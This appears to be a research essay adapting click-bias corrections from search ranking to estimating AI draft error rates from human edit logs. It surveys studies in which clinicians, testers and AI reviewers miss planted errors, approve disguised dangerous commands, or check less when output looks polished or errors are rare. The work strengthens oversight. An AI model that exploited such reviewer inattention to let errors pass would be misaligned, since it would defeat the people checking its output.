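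The invented example shows why fixed weights can't do this. The last column shows how much more a click at rank 5 would have to count than a click at rank 1 for two equally relevant results to score the same.

| True relevance of both results | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 5 | Weight needed at rank 5, relative to rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
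| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

The right weight depends on the relevance, which the engineer is trying to find out. The ratio stays constant only if trust raises the click rate by the same factor for relevant and irrelevant results, so that ε⁺ at one rank divided by ε⁺ at the other equals the same ratio for ε⁻. Vardasbi and colleagues consider this too unlikely to matter in practice.

The solution is to subtract before dividing. For each time a result appears, the *affine correction* computes

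(click − β) / α,

where "click" is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. The expected value is (αγ + β − β)/α = γ. In the invented case, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4 at rank 1, and α is 0.5 and β is 0 at rank 5:

| Method | Rank 1 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw click rate | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Affine correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True relevance | 0.50 | 0.50 |

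The main difference from weighting is that a missing click counts against a result. At rank 1, each click counts as (1 − 0.4)/0.6 = 1 and each missing click as (0 − 0.4)/0.6 = −0.67. If 70 of 100 users click, the total is 70 − 30 × 0.67, or about 50. The method penalizes results at the top because users click on them even when they are irrelevant. If there are no false clicks, β is zero and the method becomes ordinary inverse propensity weighting.

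The formula can't be used if α is zero. This happens if nobody looks at the result at a given rank, or if people who look are equally likely to click good and bad results. Either way, the clicks contain no information about relevance. If α is small but above zero, the correction is right on average but very noisy, because dividing by α magnifies chance variation in the clicks.

Agarwal and colleagues had tried to handle trust by weighting each click by ε⁺/(ε⁺ + ε⁻). In the invented case this gives the correct value, 0.50, at both ranks, but only because the formula in effect assumes that half of all results are relevant. If both results have a true relevance of 0.1, it gives 0.33 at rank 1 and 0.10 at rank 5.

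Vardasbi and colleagues tested the methods on two public collections of about 30,000 queries each, with up to eight million simulated clicks. Weighting did better than raw clicks, and Agarwal's version did better still, but neither matched a model trained on the true relevance. The affine correction came close to that model when position bias was mild, and it beat the other methods in every setting once it had more than a million clicks. With fewer clicks, it did about as well as the others or slightly worse. The simulated users followed exactly the trust model that the correction assumes, so the experiment shows that the method works if the model is right, but it provides little evidence about how well the model describes real users.

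### Measuring how often people look

These corrections require estimates of θ, and of α and β if trust matters. The most direct way to estimate θ is to reorder results at random. In the live test, Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank among the first 21. If a set of results gets clicks 40% of the time at rank 1 and 10% at rank 8, users look at rank 8 a quarter as often as at rank 1, because the results are the same at both ranks and their relevance cancels out. Users in the test looked at the least-viewed rank about 12% as often as at the top.

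Researchers can learn only the ratios between propensities from swaps. These ratios are enough to compare rankings, because doubling all the weights doesn't change which ranking is best. To get actual levels, researchers usually assume that everyone looks at the first result. *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (Petrov, Murtagh and Nagesh, 2025) cites eye-tracking evidence that the true figure is about 90% on desktop computers.

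Trust bias distorts this measurement too. In the invented case, moving a result with a relevance of 0.5 from rank 1 to rank 5 cuts its click rate from 0.70 to 0.25. An engineer who ignored trust would conclude that users look at rank 5 only 36% as often as at rank 1, when the true figure is 50%. To separate the two effects, the engineer could show some users results known to be irrelevant. The click rate of those results at each rank would be β. A search company has a reason not to do this often, since it would deliberately give users bad results.

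Even ordinary swaps have drawbacks. Petrov and colleagues at Viator, a travel company owned by Tripadvisor, explain that companies often plan live experiments months ahead. When a site has few visitors, managers may strongly resist showing some of them a worse order as a test.

### Estimating attention from the log alone

The alternative is to estimate attention and relevance together from ordinary clicks. A common method starts with a guess about the propensities, uses it to estimate how relevant each result is, and then uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This needs no experiment, but it can fail badly if the log lacks variety.

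Suppose result A always appears first and gets clicks 60% of the time, while result B always appears second and gets clicks 30% of the time. The two may be equally relevant, with users looking at the second rank half as often, or users may look at both ranks equally often and B may be half as relevant. Both explanations predict the same clicks, so we can't tell which is right, however much data this log contains. Statisticians say that the parameters, here attention and relevance, are not *identifiable*. If the search engine sometimes showed A in second place, a click rate of 30% there would point to attention, and 60% would point to relevance.

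A good search engine makes this problem worse because it consistently puts relevant results at the top, so relevance and rank are correlated throughout the log. A fitting procedure may overestimate either the attention that the top rank gets or the relevance of the results there, and still predict clicks very well. Good click predictions are therefore weak evidence that the propensities are right.

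Seeing the same query often with its results in different orders would help, but many queries are rare. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports that 70% of the queries in the first phase of the Cornell study occurred only once, although everyone was answering the same ten questions. Engineers therefore train a model to estimate relevance from features of the query and the result, so that data from one search can improve the estimates for similar ones. But the old ranking used such features to order the results, so relevance and rank may still be linked across similar searches.

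Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, describe the difficulty as circular, since good propensities require good relevance estimates and vice versa. They also show that if the affine correction uses the wrong parameters, the error remains even with unlimited data. In the invented case, setting β to 0.3 instead of 0.4 while keeping α at 0.6 changes the estimate for rank 1 from 0.50 to (0.70 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.67.

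Some errors affect rankings less than others. In the 2020 simulations, the fitted values of α were often too low, but the resulting rankings were nearly as good as those with the true values. Multiplying every α by the same number changes the scale of the scores but not their order, whereas an error in β can change the order.

The 2021 paper proposes a way to avoid this circularity. It groups results that users are equally likely to look at, such as all those at rank 3, and compares their click rates. If some are relevant and others aren't, the rates should form two clusters, and a result's cluster indicates whether it is probably relevant. The method doesn't require knowing the propensity. But each result must be shown enough times for the clusters to separate, and the method would probably work poorly if nearly every result at the top rank were relevant, because there would be only one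 cluster.

Petrov and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the relevance of results from 0 to 100 for 8,439 searches on Viator. They then compared click rates at different positions for results with the same score. If results with a score of 85 are clicked half as often in the fourth position as in the first, users look at the fourth position half as often. The method also worked for Viator's grid of results, where attention doesn't simply decline from one position to the next. In the second row, users were about 10% more likely to look at the fourth item than the third.

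The method works only if, among results with the same score, those near the top are no more relevant than those further down. Petrov and colleagues checked this by estimating propensities separately for results with excellent, good and fair scores, and the three curves were almost identical. That is encouraging, but Viator's ranking may use information that the language model doesn't have. If it does to the same extent at every score level, all three curves would be wrong in the same way. A ranking trained with these propensities matched the existing one on a standard measure and did about 2% better on one that gives more weight to searches where the customer booked something far down the list. Petrov and colleagues had not yet tested it on live customers.

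### Clicks that the affine correction can't fix

Researchers kept finding corrections for new types of bias, but *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) proves that the most widely used family of methods, counterfactual estimation, cannot correct every bias, even once someone has described it. These methods give each click one value and each missing click another, then take the average. Both values may depend on how the result was displayed. Inverse propensity weighting and the affine correction both work this way.

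An average of two fixed values changes linearly with the click rate, so it can recover relevance only if the click rate is a linear function of relevance for each way of displaying the result. If the real relationship between click rate and relevance is a curve, no choice of values gives an unbiased estimate. Oosterhuis also proves that more data doesn't help, because a biased method of this type converges on the wrong answer.

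He gives a plausible example of a curve. Suppose a user reads every result and picks one with probability proportional to its relevance. If the relevance of all the other results totals 0.01, the click rate for a result with relevance γ is γ/(γ + 0.01). A result with a relevance of 0.01 gets 50% of the clicks, one with 0.1 gets 91%, and one with 1.0 gets 99%. The last two differ tenfold in relevance but by only eight percentage points in click rate, because even the weaker one is far more relevant than all the alternatives combined. The Cornell students settled for worse results on worse pages, which suggests that real clicks work at least partly like this.

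Click rate is still an affine function of relevance for some user behaviour that looks more complicated. If users read down the page and stop at the first result they like, the click rate for the fourth result is its relevance multiplied by the chance that they didn't stop earlier. That chance depends on the results above and not on the fourth result, so plotting the fourth result's click rate against its relevance gives a straight line.

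An engineer can instead fit a full model of user behaviour, including any curves, to the log. Oosterhuis's restriction doesn't apply to such models, but their guarantees are much weaker. He shows that, even with unlimited data, fitting a model recovers the true relevance only if no other values fit equally well. This is the same problem as in results A and B. He notes that it is hard to know in practice when the condition holds.

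### When users differ

A single propensity for each rank describes an average user, but some people read the whole page and others look only at the top. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that using one propensity for everyone causes bias when users also differ in what they search for. Suppose that users on average look at the second result 40% of the time, but a certain query comes only from someone who looks at it 50% of the time. If the second result has a relevance of 0.6, it gets clicks 30% of the time. Dividing the click rate by the average propensity gives 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which is too high. If everyone made the same searches, these errors would cancel out.

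Niu and colleagues average the propensities of the people who made a particular search. Using each user's own propensity would also remove the bias, but with more noise, because a rare click from someone who hardly ever looks that far down the results would get an enormous weight.

They tested this on the Yahoo collection with a million simulated searches by ten groups of users. The groups ranged from users who read all ten results to users who had only an 18% chance of looking at the second. The table shows the quality of the top five results on a scale where 1 is a perfect order.

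| Training data | Propensities known | Propensities estimated from clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Weighted by the average user | 0.677 | 0.659 |
| Weighted by each user group | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| Weighted by the people who made the search | 0.706 | 0.700 |
| Human relevance ratings | 0.713 | 0.713 |

When the researchers had to estimate the propensities, weighting by the average user gave worse results than making no correction. The standard method may therefore do harm when an engineer applies it to a varied group of users.

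Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern with data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They had to simulate the clicks there too, because the large log of real clicks that Baidu has published contains no information about users. They also tested their method on 299,417 real search sessions from a commercial search engine, and report that it improves on existing methods overall. Correction logs could have the same problem if, for example, the most careful clinicians also handle the most difficult messages.

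## Applying the click model to reviewed drafts

The click formula used by Vardasbi and colleagues can describe a correction log with little more than a change of labels, because reviewers, like searchers, must see something before they can react to it, and they sometimes react for the wrong reason. Applying the formula to drafts is a derivation rather than an empirical finding, and the worked examples use invented figures.

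### From clicks to edits

Take a large set of drafts, each of which is either correct or wrong, and count rejections as edits. Four quantities matter:

- *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, which the evaluator wants to know.
- *r* is the *reading rate*, the probability that a reviewer examines a draft closely enough to notice an error.
- *d* is the probability that a reviewer who reads a wrong draft corrects it.
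- *f* is the probability that a reviewer who reads a correct draft edits it anyway.

If reviewers edit only what they read, then

P(edit) = r[de + f(1 − e)].

Let c = rd and n = rf. The *catch rate* c is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, and the *needless-edit rate* n is the share of correct drafts that they change. The formula becomes

P(edit) = ce + n(1 − e),

and solving for e gives

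e = (P(edit) − n) / (c − n).

This is the affine correction again, with n in place of β and c − n in place of α. An evaluator needs only c and n, not r, d and f separately, which helps because a missed error looks the same in the log whether the reviewer skipped the sentence or read it and believed it. For example, PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a study in which physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average. That puts c at about one third but doesn't show how many misses came from skimming.

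The edit rate alone can't determine the error rate e. Suppose reviewers edit 12% of all drafts and needlessly edit 5% of the correct ones (n). The error rate could be 20% with a catch rate c of 40%, or 10% with a catch rate of 75%. Evaluators have to estimate c and n separately, for instance by putting known mistakes into some drafts.

The result also describes a set of drafts rather than any particular one. A search engine can show the same link to thousands of people, but usually only one person reviews a draft.

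### A worse model with fewer edits

Suppose a hospital uses model A, which gets 20% of its drafts wrong. Reviewers read half of the drafts closely, correct 80% of the wrong drafts they read, and needlessly edit 10% of the correct drafts they read. Out of 1,000 drafts, 200 are wrong, and reviewers read 100 of those and correct 80. They also read 400 of the 800 correct drafts and edit 40. The log contains 120 edits, so reviewers edited 12% of the drafts.

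Dividing by the reading rate, as in inverse propensity weighting, gives 24%. This corrects for the unread drafts, but it counts needless edits as errors and misses errors that reviewers read but didn't notice. The affine correction accounts for both. With c = 0.40 and n = 0.05, it gives (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.40 − 0.05) = 0.20, the true error rate.

The hospital then switches to model B, which gets 25% of its drafts wrong but writes more smoothly. Reviewers now read only 30% of the drafts closely, though d and f stay the same. They edit 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 8.25% of the drafts.

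| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20% | 25% |
| Drafts that reviewers edit | 12% | 8.25% |
| Edit rate divided by the reading rate | 24% | 27.5% |
| Affine correction with the model's own c and n | 20% | 25% |
| Affine correction with A's c and n | 20% | 9.3% |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 12% | 19% |

B makes more errors than A, and reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so 190 wrong drafts now go out for every 1,000, up from 120 with A. By edit rate, though, B looks about a third better. An evaluator who applies the affine correction with the rates measured for A will be even further off, concluding that B has more than halved the error rate.

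The 9.3% is also plausible. If the reading rate had fallen to 15%, reviewers would have edited about 4% of B's drafts, and A's rates would have given a negative error rate, so the evaluator would at least have known that something was wrong. B would also look better than A with a smaller loss of attention, since it gets fewer edits at any reading rate below about 44%.

### Does polish reduce reading?

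There is some indirect evidence that people check polished work less. Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its model Claude for its *AI Fluency Index*. In conversations where Claude produced output such as a document, an app or code, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. The finished look may have discouraged checking. But Anthropic notes that users may have tested the output elsewhere, or accuracy may have mattered less for those tasks.

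*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which people edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They changed the AI's abstracts less, and they were more confident in their edits when an abstract read smoothly. They may have examined the AI's abstracts less closely, or those abstracts may have needed less work.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows more directly that the reading rate can change while the drafts stay equally bad. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a language model check drafted briefs against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Lijo notes that the experiment is not direct evidence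 about people.

Even if a reviewer's beliefs were accurate, their catch rate would depend on the AI model. In Lijo's mathematical model, reviewers weigh the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The best policy is then to check just enough that 0.85% of drafts go out wrong, or not to check at all if the AI model's error rate is already below that.

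If reviewers follow this policy and make no needless edits, they will correct 9.15% of drafts from a model with a 10% error rate, and 1.15% from a model with a 2% error rate. Corrections fall by a factor of eight, although errors fall only by a factor of five. An evaluator who kept using the first model's catch rate would estimate the second model's error rate at 1.3%. Evaluators should therefore measure c and n again whenever the model changes, and probably whenever reviewers' opinion of it changes.

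### Position within a document

The same formula works for parts of a document, with a separate reading rate for each part. Suppose 10% of paragraphs contain an error, regardless of position, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they read and make no needless edits. If they closely read 70% of opening paragraphs and 30% of closing paragraphs, they will edit 5.6% of opening paragraphs and 2.4% of closing ones.

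Closing paragraphs seem more than twice as accurate as opening ones, but after review 7.6% of them still contain an error, compared with 4.4% of opening paragraphs.

Dividing the edit rates by the reading rates gives 8% for both openings and endings. The comparison is now correct, but 8% understates the error rate because clinicians miss a fifth of the errors they read. Needless edits can also distort the comparison. If clinicians also rewrite 20% of the correct opening paragraphs they read, perhaps to sound warmer, they will edit 18.2% of all openings. Dividing by the reading rates then gives 26% for openings and 8% for endings, so the evaluator has to subtract the needless edits first.

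Code review, in which programmers check each other's changes file by file, offers experimental evidence that position matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants to review a change to five files. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files at random.

| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
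|---|---|---|
| A condition that leaves out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. The effect of position was statistically significant only for the first defect. Some errors may be about equally easy to spot in any position, but the groups are too small to establish that the two defects differed in this way. Around three quarters of the participants didn't think position had affected whether they found a given defect, so asking reviewers how evenly they read is unlikely to help.

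The effect on finished software seems to be much smaller. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 sets of changes on GitHub and checked whether the next change to each file included a bug fix. It did for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The review model predicts an effect in this direction, but the association is very weak. Only large sets of changes have a thirtieth file, and the size of a set was itself related to later bug fixes.

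Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, perhaps because reviewers comment most on the files with the most problems.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that, for a common type of click model, an evaluator can work out reading rates from the log itself only if the same items, or very similar ones, appear in different positions. Many documents don't meet that condition. Clinical notes often end with the treatment plan, so a low edit rate at the end could mean that the plans are good or that the reader is tired. Where order matters less, as with the files in a code change or the findings in a list, software could shuffle the items.

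As with search results, shuffling reveals only the ratios between reading rates. Some people approve drafts without reading anything, so it would be risky to calculate the actual rates by assuming that every reviewer reads the first paragraph closely.

### When nobody reads the draft

*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) uses the standard click model, in which a result gets no click if the user doesn't see it. Similarly, a draft gets no edit if the reviewer doesn't read it, however bad it is. But where unedited drafts count as accepted, unread drafts do too, even though nobody approved them.

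The difference matters if an evaluator starts from acceptances instead of edits. Subtracting the edit rate from one gives

P(accept) = (1 − c) + (c − n)(1 − e).

The first term is the acceptance rate for completely wrong drafts, which is 60% for model A and 76% for model B. This rate rises to 100% if nobody reads the drafts, whereas the equivalent term in the click model, the click rate for a completely irrelevant result, falls to zero if nobody looks at the result.

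Inverse propensity weighting therefore fails if applied to acceptances. Reviewers accept 88% of A's drafts, and dividing by the reading rate of 0.5 gives an impossible 176%, because the acceptances already include all the drafts that nobody read.

Acceptance is still some evidence of quality. Reviewers accept 880 of A's drafts, and 120 of those (13.6%) are wrong, compared with 20% of all A's drafts. For B, the error rate is 20.7% among accepted drafts and 25% overall. The less reviewers read, the more closely the accepted drafts resemble a random sample of the model's output.

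### Why the type of error matters

Drafts are easier to handle than search results in one respect. A searcher chooses among several results, so clicks on one can depend on the others in ways that no affine correction can undo. A reviewer normally judges one draft at a time, which mostly avoids this problem.

Another condition that Oosterhuis derives is harder to meet. The correction may depend on how an item was displayed but not on the item's quality. For drafts, this means two errors in the same place must have the same chance of being caught, which is clearly unrealistic.

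*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a large difference between types of error, although its reviewers were language models, which checked draft answer keys with planted mistakes. The two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of wrong entries, but only 10% and 15% of missing ones. The largest caught 38% of missing entries but also suggested more than five unnecessary additions per already correct answer key, so both c and n in the review model were higher.

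The review formula still works despite such differences as long as the mix of errors stays the same, because c is then a stable average. Suppose that half of model A's errors are false statements, which reviewers catch 60% of the time, and half are omissions, which they catch 20% of the time, giving the original average of 40%. Now suppose that a new model also gets 20% of its drafts wrong, but three quarters of its errors are omissions. The catch rate drops to 30% and reviewers edit 10% of the drafts. With the old rates, the affine correction gives an error rate of 14.3%, more than a quarter below the true rate, because the new model's errors are harder to catch. An evaluator could avoid this by estimating c for each type of error, provided the log records which type each edit corrected.

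### When the catch rate equals the needless-edit rate

If c equals n, reviewers edit the same share of drafts whether 1% or 90% of them are wrong. The log then contains no information about e, just as clicks contain no information about relevance when α is zero.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) contains a nearly exact example, again with an AI reviewer. A language model flagged 9.6% of clinical notes with a planted omission and 8.9% of notes with no error. If omissions were the only errors, it would flag about 9% of notes whether none or all of them had omissions. It flagged 84% of notes with added or altered content, so its flags could give a good estimate of how common those errors are. The researchers had asked the model only whether each note was faithful to the consultation. When they also asked about completeness, it found more omissions but raised more false alarms.

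Estimates become very noisy well before c and n are equal. If c and n are known exactly, chance variation in the number of edits across 1,000 of model A's drafts gives a margin of about six percentage points either side of the 20% error rate. If c were 0.10 instead of 0.40, the margin would be about 29 points, which is too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

The value of c can even be smaller than n, in which case more edits suggest better drafts. This could happen if a reviewer polishes the style of sound drafts but lets confident mistakes through. Vardasbi and colleagues note that the affine correction handles the equivalent case for clicks by reversing their meaning. That works only if the evaluator knows that c is smaller than n, and most people looking at a log would assume the opposite.

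### Errors nobody can catch

Reviewers can't catch some errors however carefully they read, and d is zero for these errors. For example, if a patient stopped taking a drug last week and nobody has told the clinician, the clinician can't spot the error in a draft written as if the patient still takes it.

Search engineers have a similar problem when nobody looks at results at a certain rank. They can move a result up the page, but moving the sentence about the drug to the top of the draft wouldn't help the clinician.

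Suppose that a quarter of model A's wrong drafts contain only errors of this kind, and that the original catch rate of 40% applies to the rest. Reviewers treat the drafts with hidden errors like correct ones and needlessly edit 5% of them. The total edit rate is then 10.25%, and the affine correction gives an error rate of 15%. The true rate is 20%, but the correction counts the drafts with hidden errors as correct. This mistake can't be detected from the log, and collecting more of the same data won't fix it.

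Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Adding reviewers with different strengths can therefore reduce the number of errors that nobody catches, but may not eliminate them. Litvak could count those seven only because he had planted them, since in an ordinary log they would have looked like correct passages.

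### Edits change the text being judged

Unlike a click, which leaves the search result as it was, an edit changes the draft, and evaluators often use the edited draft as the correct answer.

The formula assumes that a reviewer who edits a wrong draft fixes its error, but a reviewer may soften the greeting and miss a wrong dose. If reviewers who miss an error in one of A's drafts still make unrelated edits 10% of the time, A's edit rate rises only from 12% to 12.2%, and if they do so half the time, it rises to 13%. An evaluator could define c as the chance that reviewers edit a wrong draft for any reason, but c would no longer measure the share of errors they fix. Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct drafts, and an evaluator who trusts the final text would then count the model's correct version as a mistake.

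Finally, the draft can influence what the reviewer considers correct. This effect, called *anchoring*, keeps the corrected text closer to the draft than independent work would be. The clinician who changed three weeks to four in the norovirus reply might have chosen a different period, or none at all, without the draft. The log would show a small edit either way. Adjusting for the reading rate can't fix this, since the clinician may have read every word. To measure the effect, an evaluator would need to know what clinicians write when they haven't seen a draft.

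## How often reviewers catch errors in AI output

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors only if they know which drafts are wrong before the reviewers see them, so they usually plant the errors themselves. In these experiments, reviewers miss anywhere from under 10% to nearly 90% of the errors, depending on the task, how common the errors are, and what the reviewers are used to approving.

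### Physicians answering patients

The catch rate of about one third for patient messages comes from an experiment by Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* (2025). According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, the researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 simulated messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One had a misspelled drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

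Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to adequately address each of the four errors, and only one corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed the error in each one, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Physicians edited 55% to 65% of the wrong drafts but fixed only about a third. An evaluator who used a correction log and assumed that every edit to a wrong draft fixed it would estimate a catch rate nearly twice the true one.

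The experiment was small, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a patient message. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. Errors were fairly common, at four in 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, they might do worse with a system that makes fewer mistakes.

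### Approving an agent's commands

To test a quicker kind of review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they had to approve commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

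Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5%. Using both together would have raised the share of blocked commands to only 89.6%.

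Anthropic has an interest in this result. It published the study in the article where it announced that automated approval would become the default and promoted the feature as a way to get more work done. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something.

Figures from ordinary use suggest that users' attention depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent would do, and most users probably have an opinion about that. A permission prompt may show a technical command, and a user may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day.

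Neither figure measures how often reviewers catch errors. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and users may reject a plan simply because they have changed their minds. If users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and never refused a safe one, their refusal of 3% of prompts would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous (0.03/0.136). That is implausible, so most refusals must have other causes, and the number of refusals is a very poor measure of how often the agent proposes something dangerous.

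### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. People who miss an error in an AI draft might have made the same error on their own, so to show that the AI contributed, researchers have to compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive correct advice or none.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of them the original recommendations and the other half a version with errors inserted into three of the six. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with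 the original advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a larger difference among radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

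| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) isolated the harm by having nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In ten scans, the AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). The three least experienced readers rated these structures as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings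 either way.

The same AI raised the share of real aneurysms detected across all nine readers from 88% to 97% and cut reading time by about a quarter. A tool can therefore make reviewers better overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes, and a correction log depends on them catching those mistakes.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may help reviewers catch its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays, gave an answer, and then saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The task differed from Dratsch's, so the two studies are only loosely comparable. Someone reviewing a drafted reply usually sees the draft before thinking of an answer, which is closer to the situation of Dratsch's radiologists.

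Reviewers sometimes correct an AI's errors more often than a person's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms by an AI or by another radiologist. With the correctness of the first reading held equal, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI, mainly because they corrected its false alarms, some of which may have been easy to recognise. Telling them who or what had done the first reading raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%.

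The study gives both rates in the review formula. The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings, so c was 48%. They changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones to a wrong answer, so n was 5%. They overturned 16% of all readings, although 25% were wrong. They corrected 49% of false alarms but only 38% of missed cancers, which again suggests that omissions are harder to catch. These rates pool AI and human first readings, and the readers knew they were in an experiment with many cancers.

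AI can also shift reviewers' attention from one type of error to another. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Counting their comments would therefore have been a misleading way to measure whether reviewing had improved.

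### When errors are rare

As AI models improve, reviewers encounter fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of images. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively.

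Experts at work also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed a known cancer, but the cases were added so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to someone expecting them.

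The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, which the researchers couldn't avoid because radiologists would notice if half their patients suddenly had cancer. But the result agrees with many experiments that changed only the frequency of targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, although their ability to tell targets from other objects doesn't reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that journals favored striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

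People searching for rare targets also give up sooner, and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and in most of their analyses the researchers attributed the greater part of this effect to mind wandering. If the same is true of reviewing, a log of corrections may lose value partly because the work is dull and reviewers' minds wander.

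All these experiments involve images, and reading a draft is a different task. Many laboratory studies also tell participants after every image whether they were right, while reviewers rarely find out straight away. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect is larger with immediate feedback, so it may be weaker in everyday reviewing.

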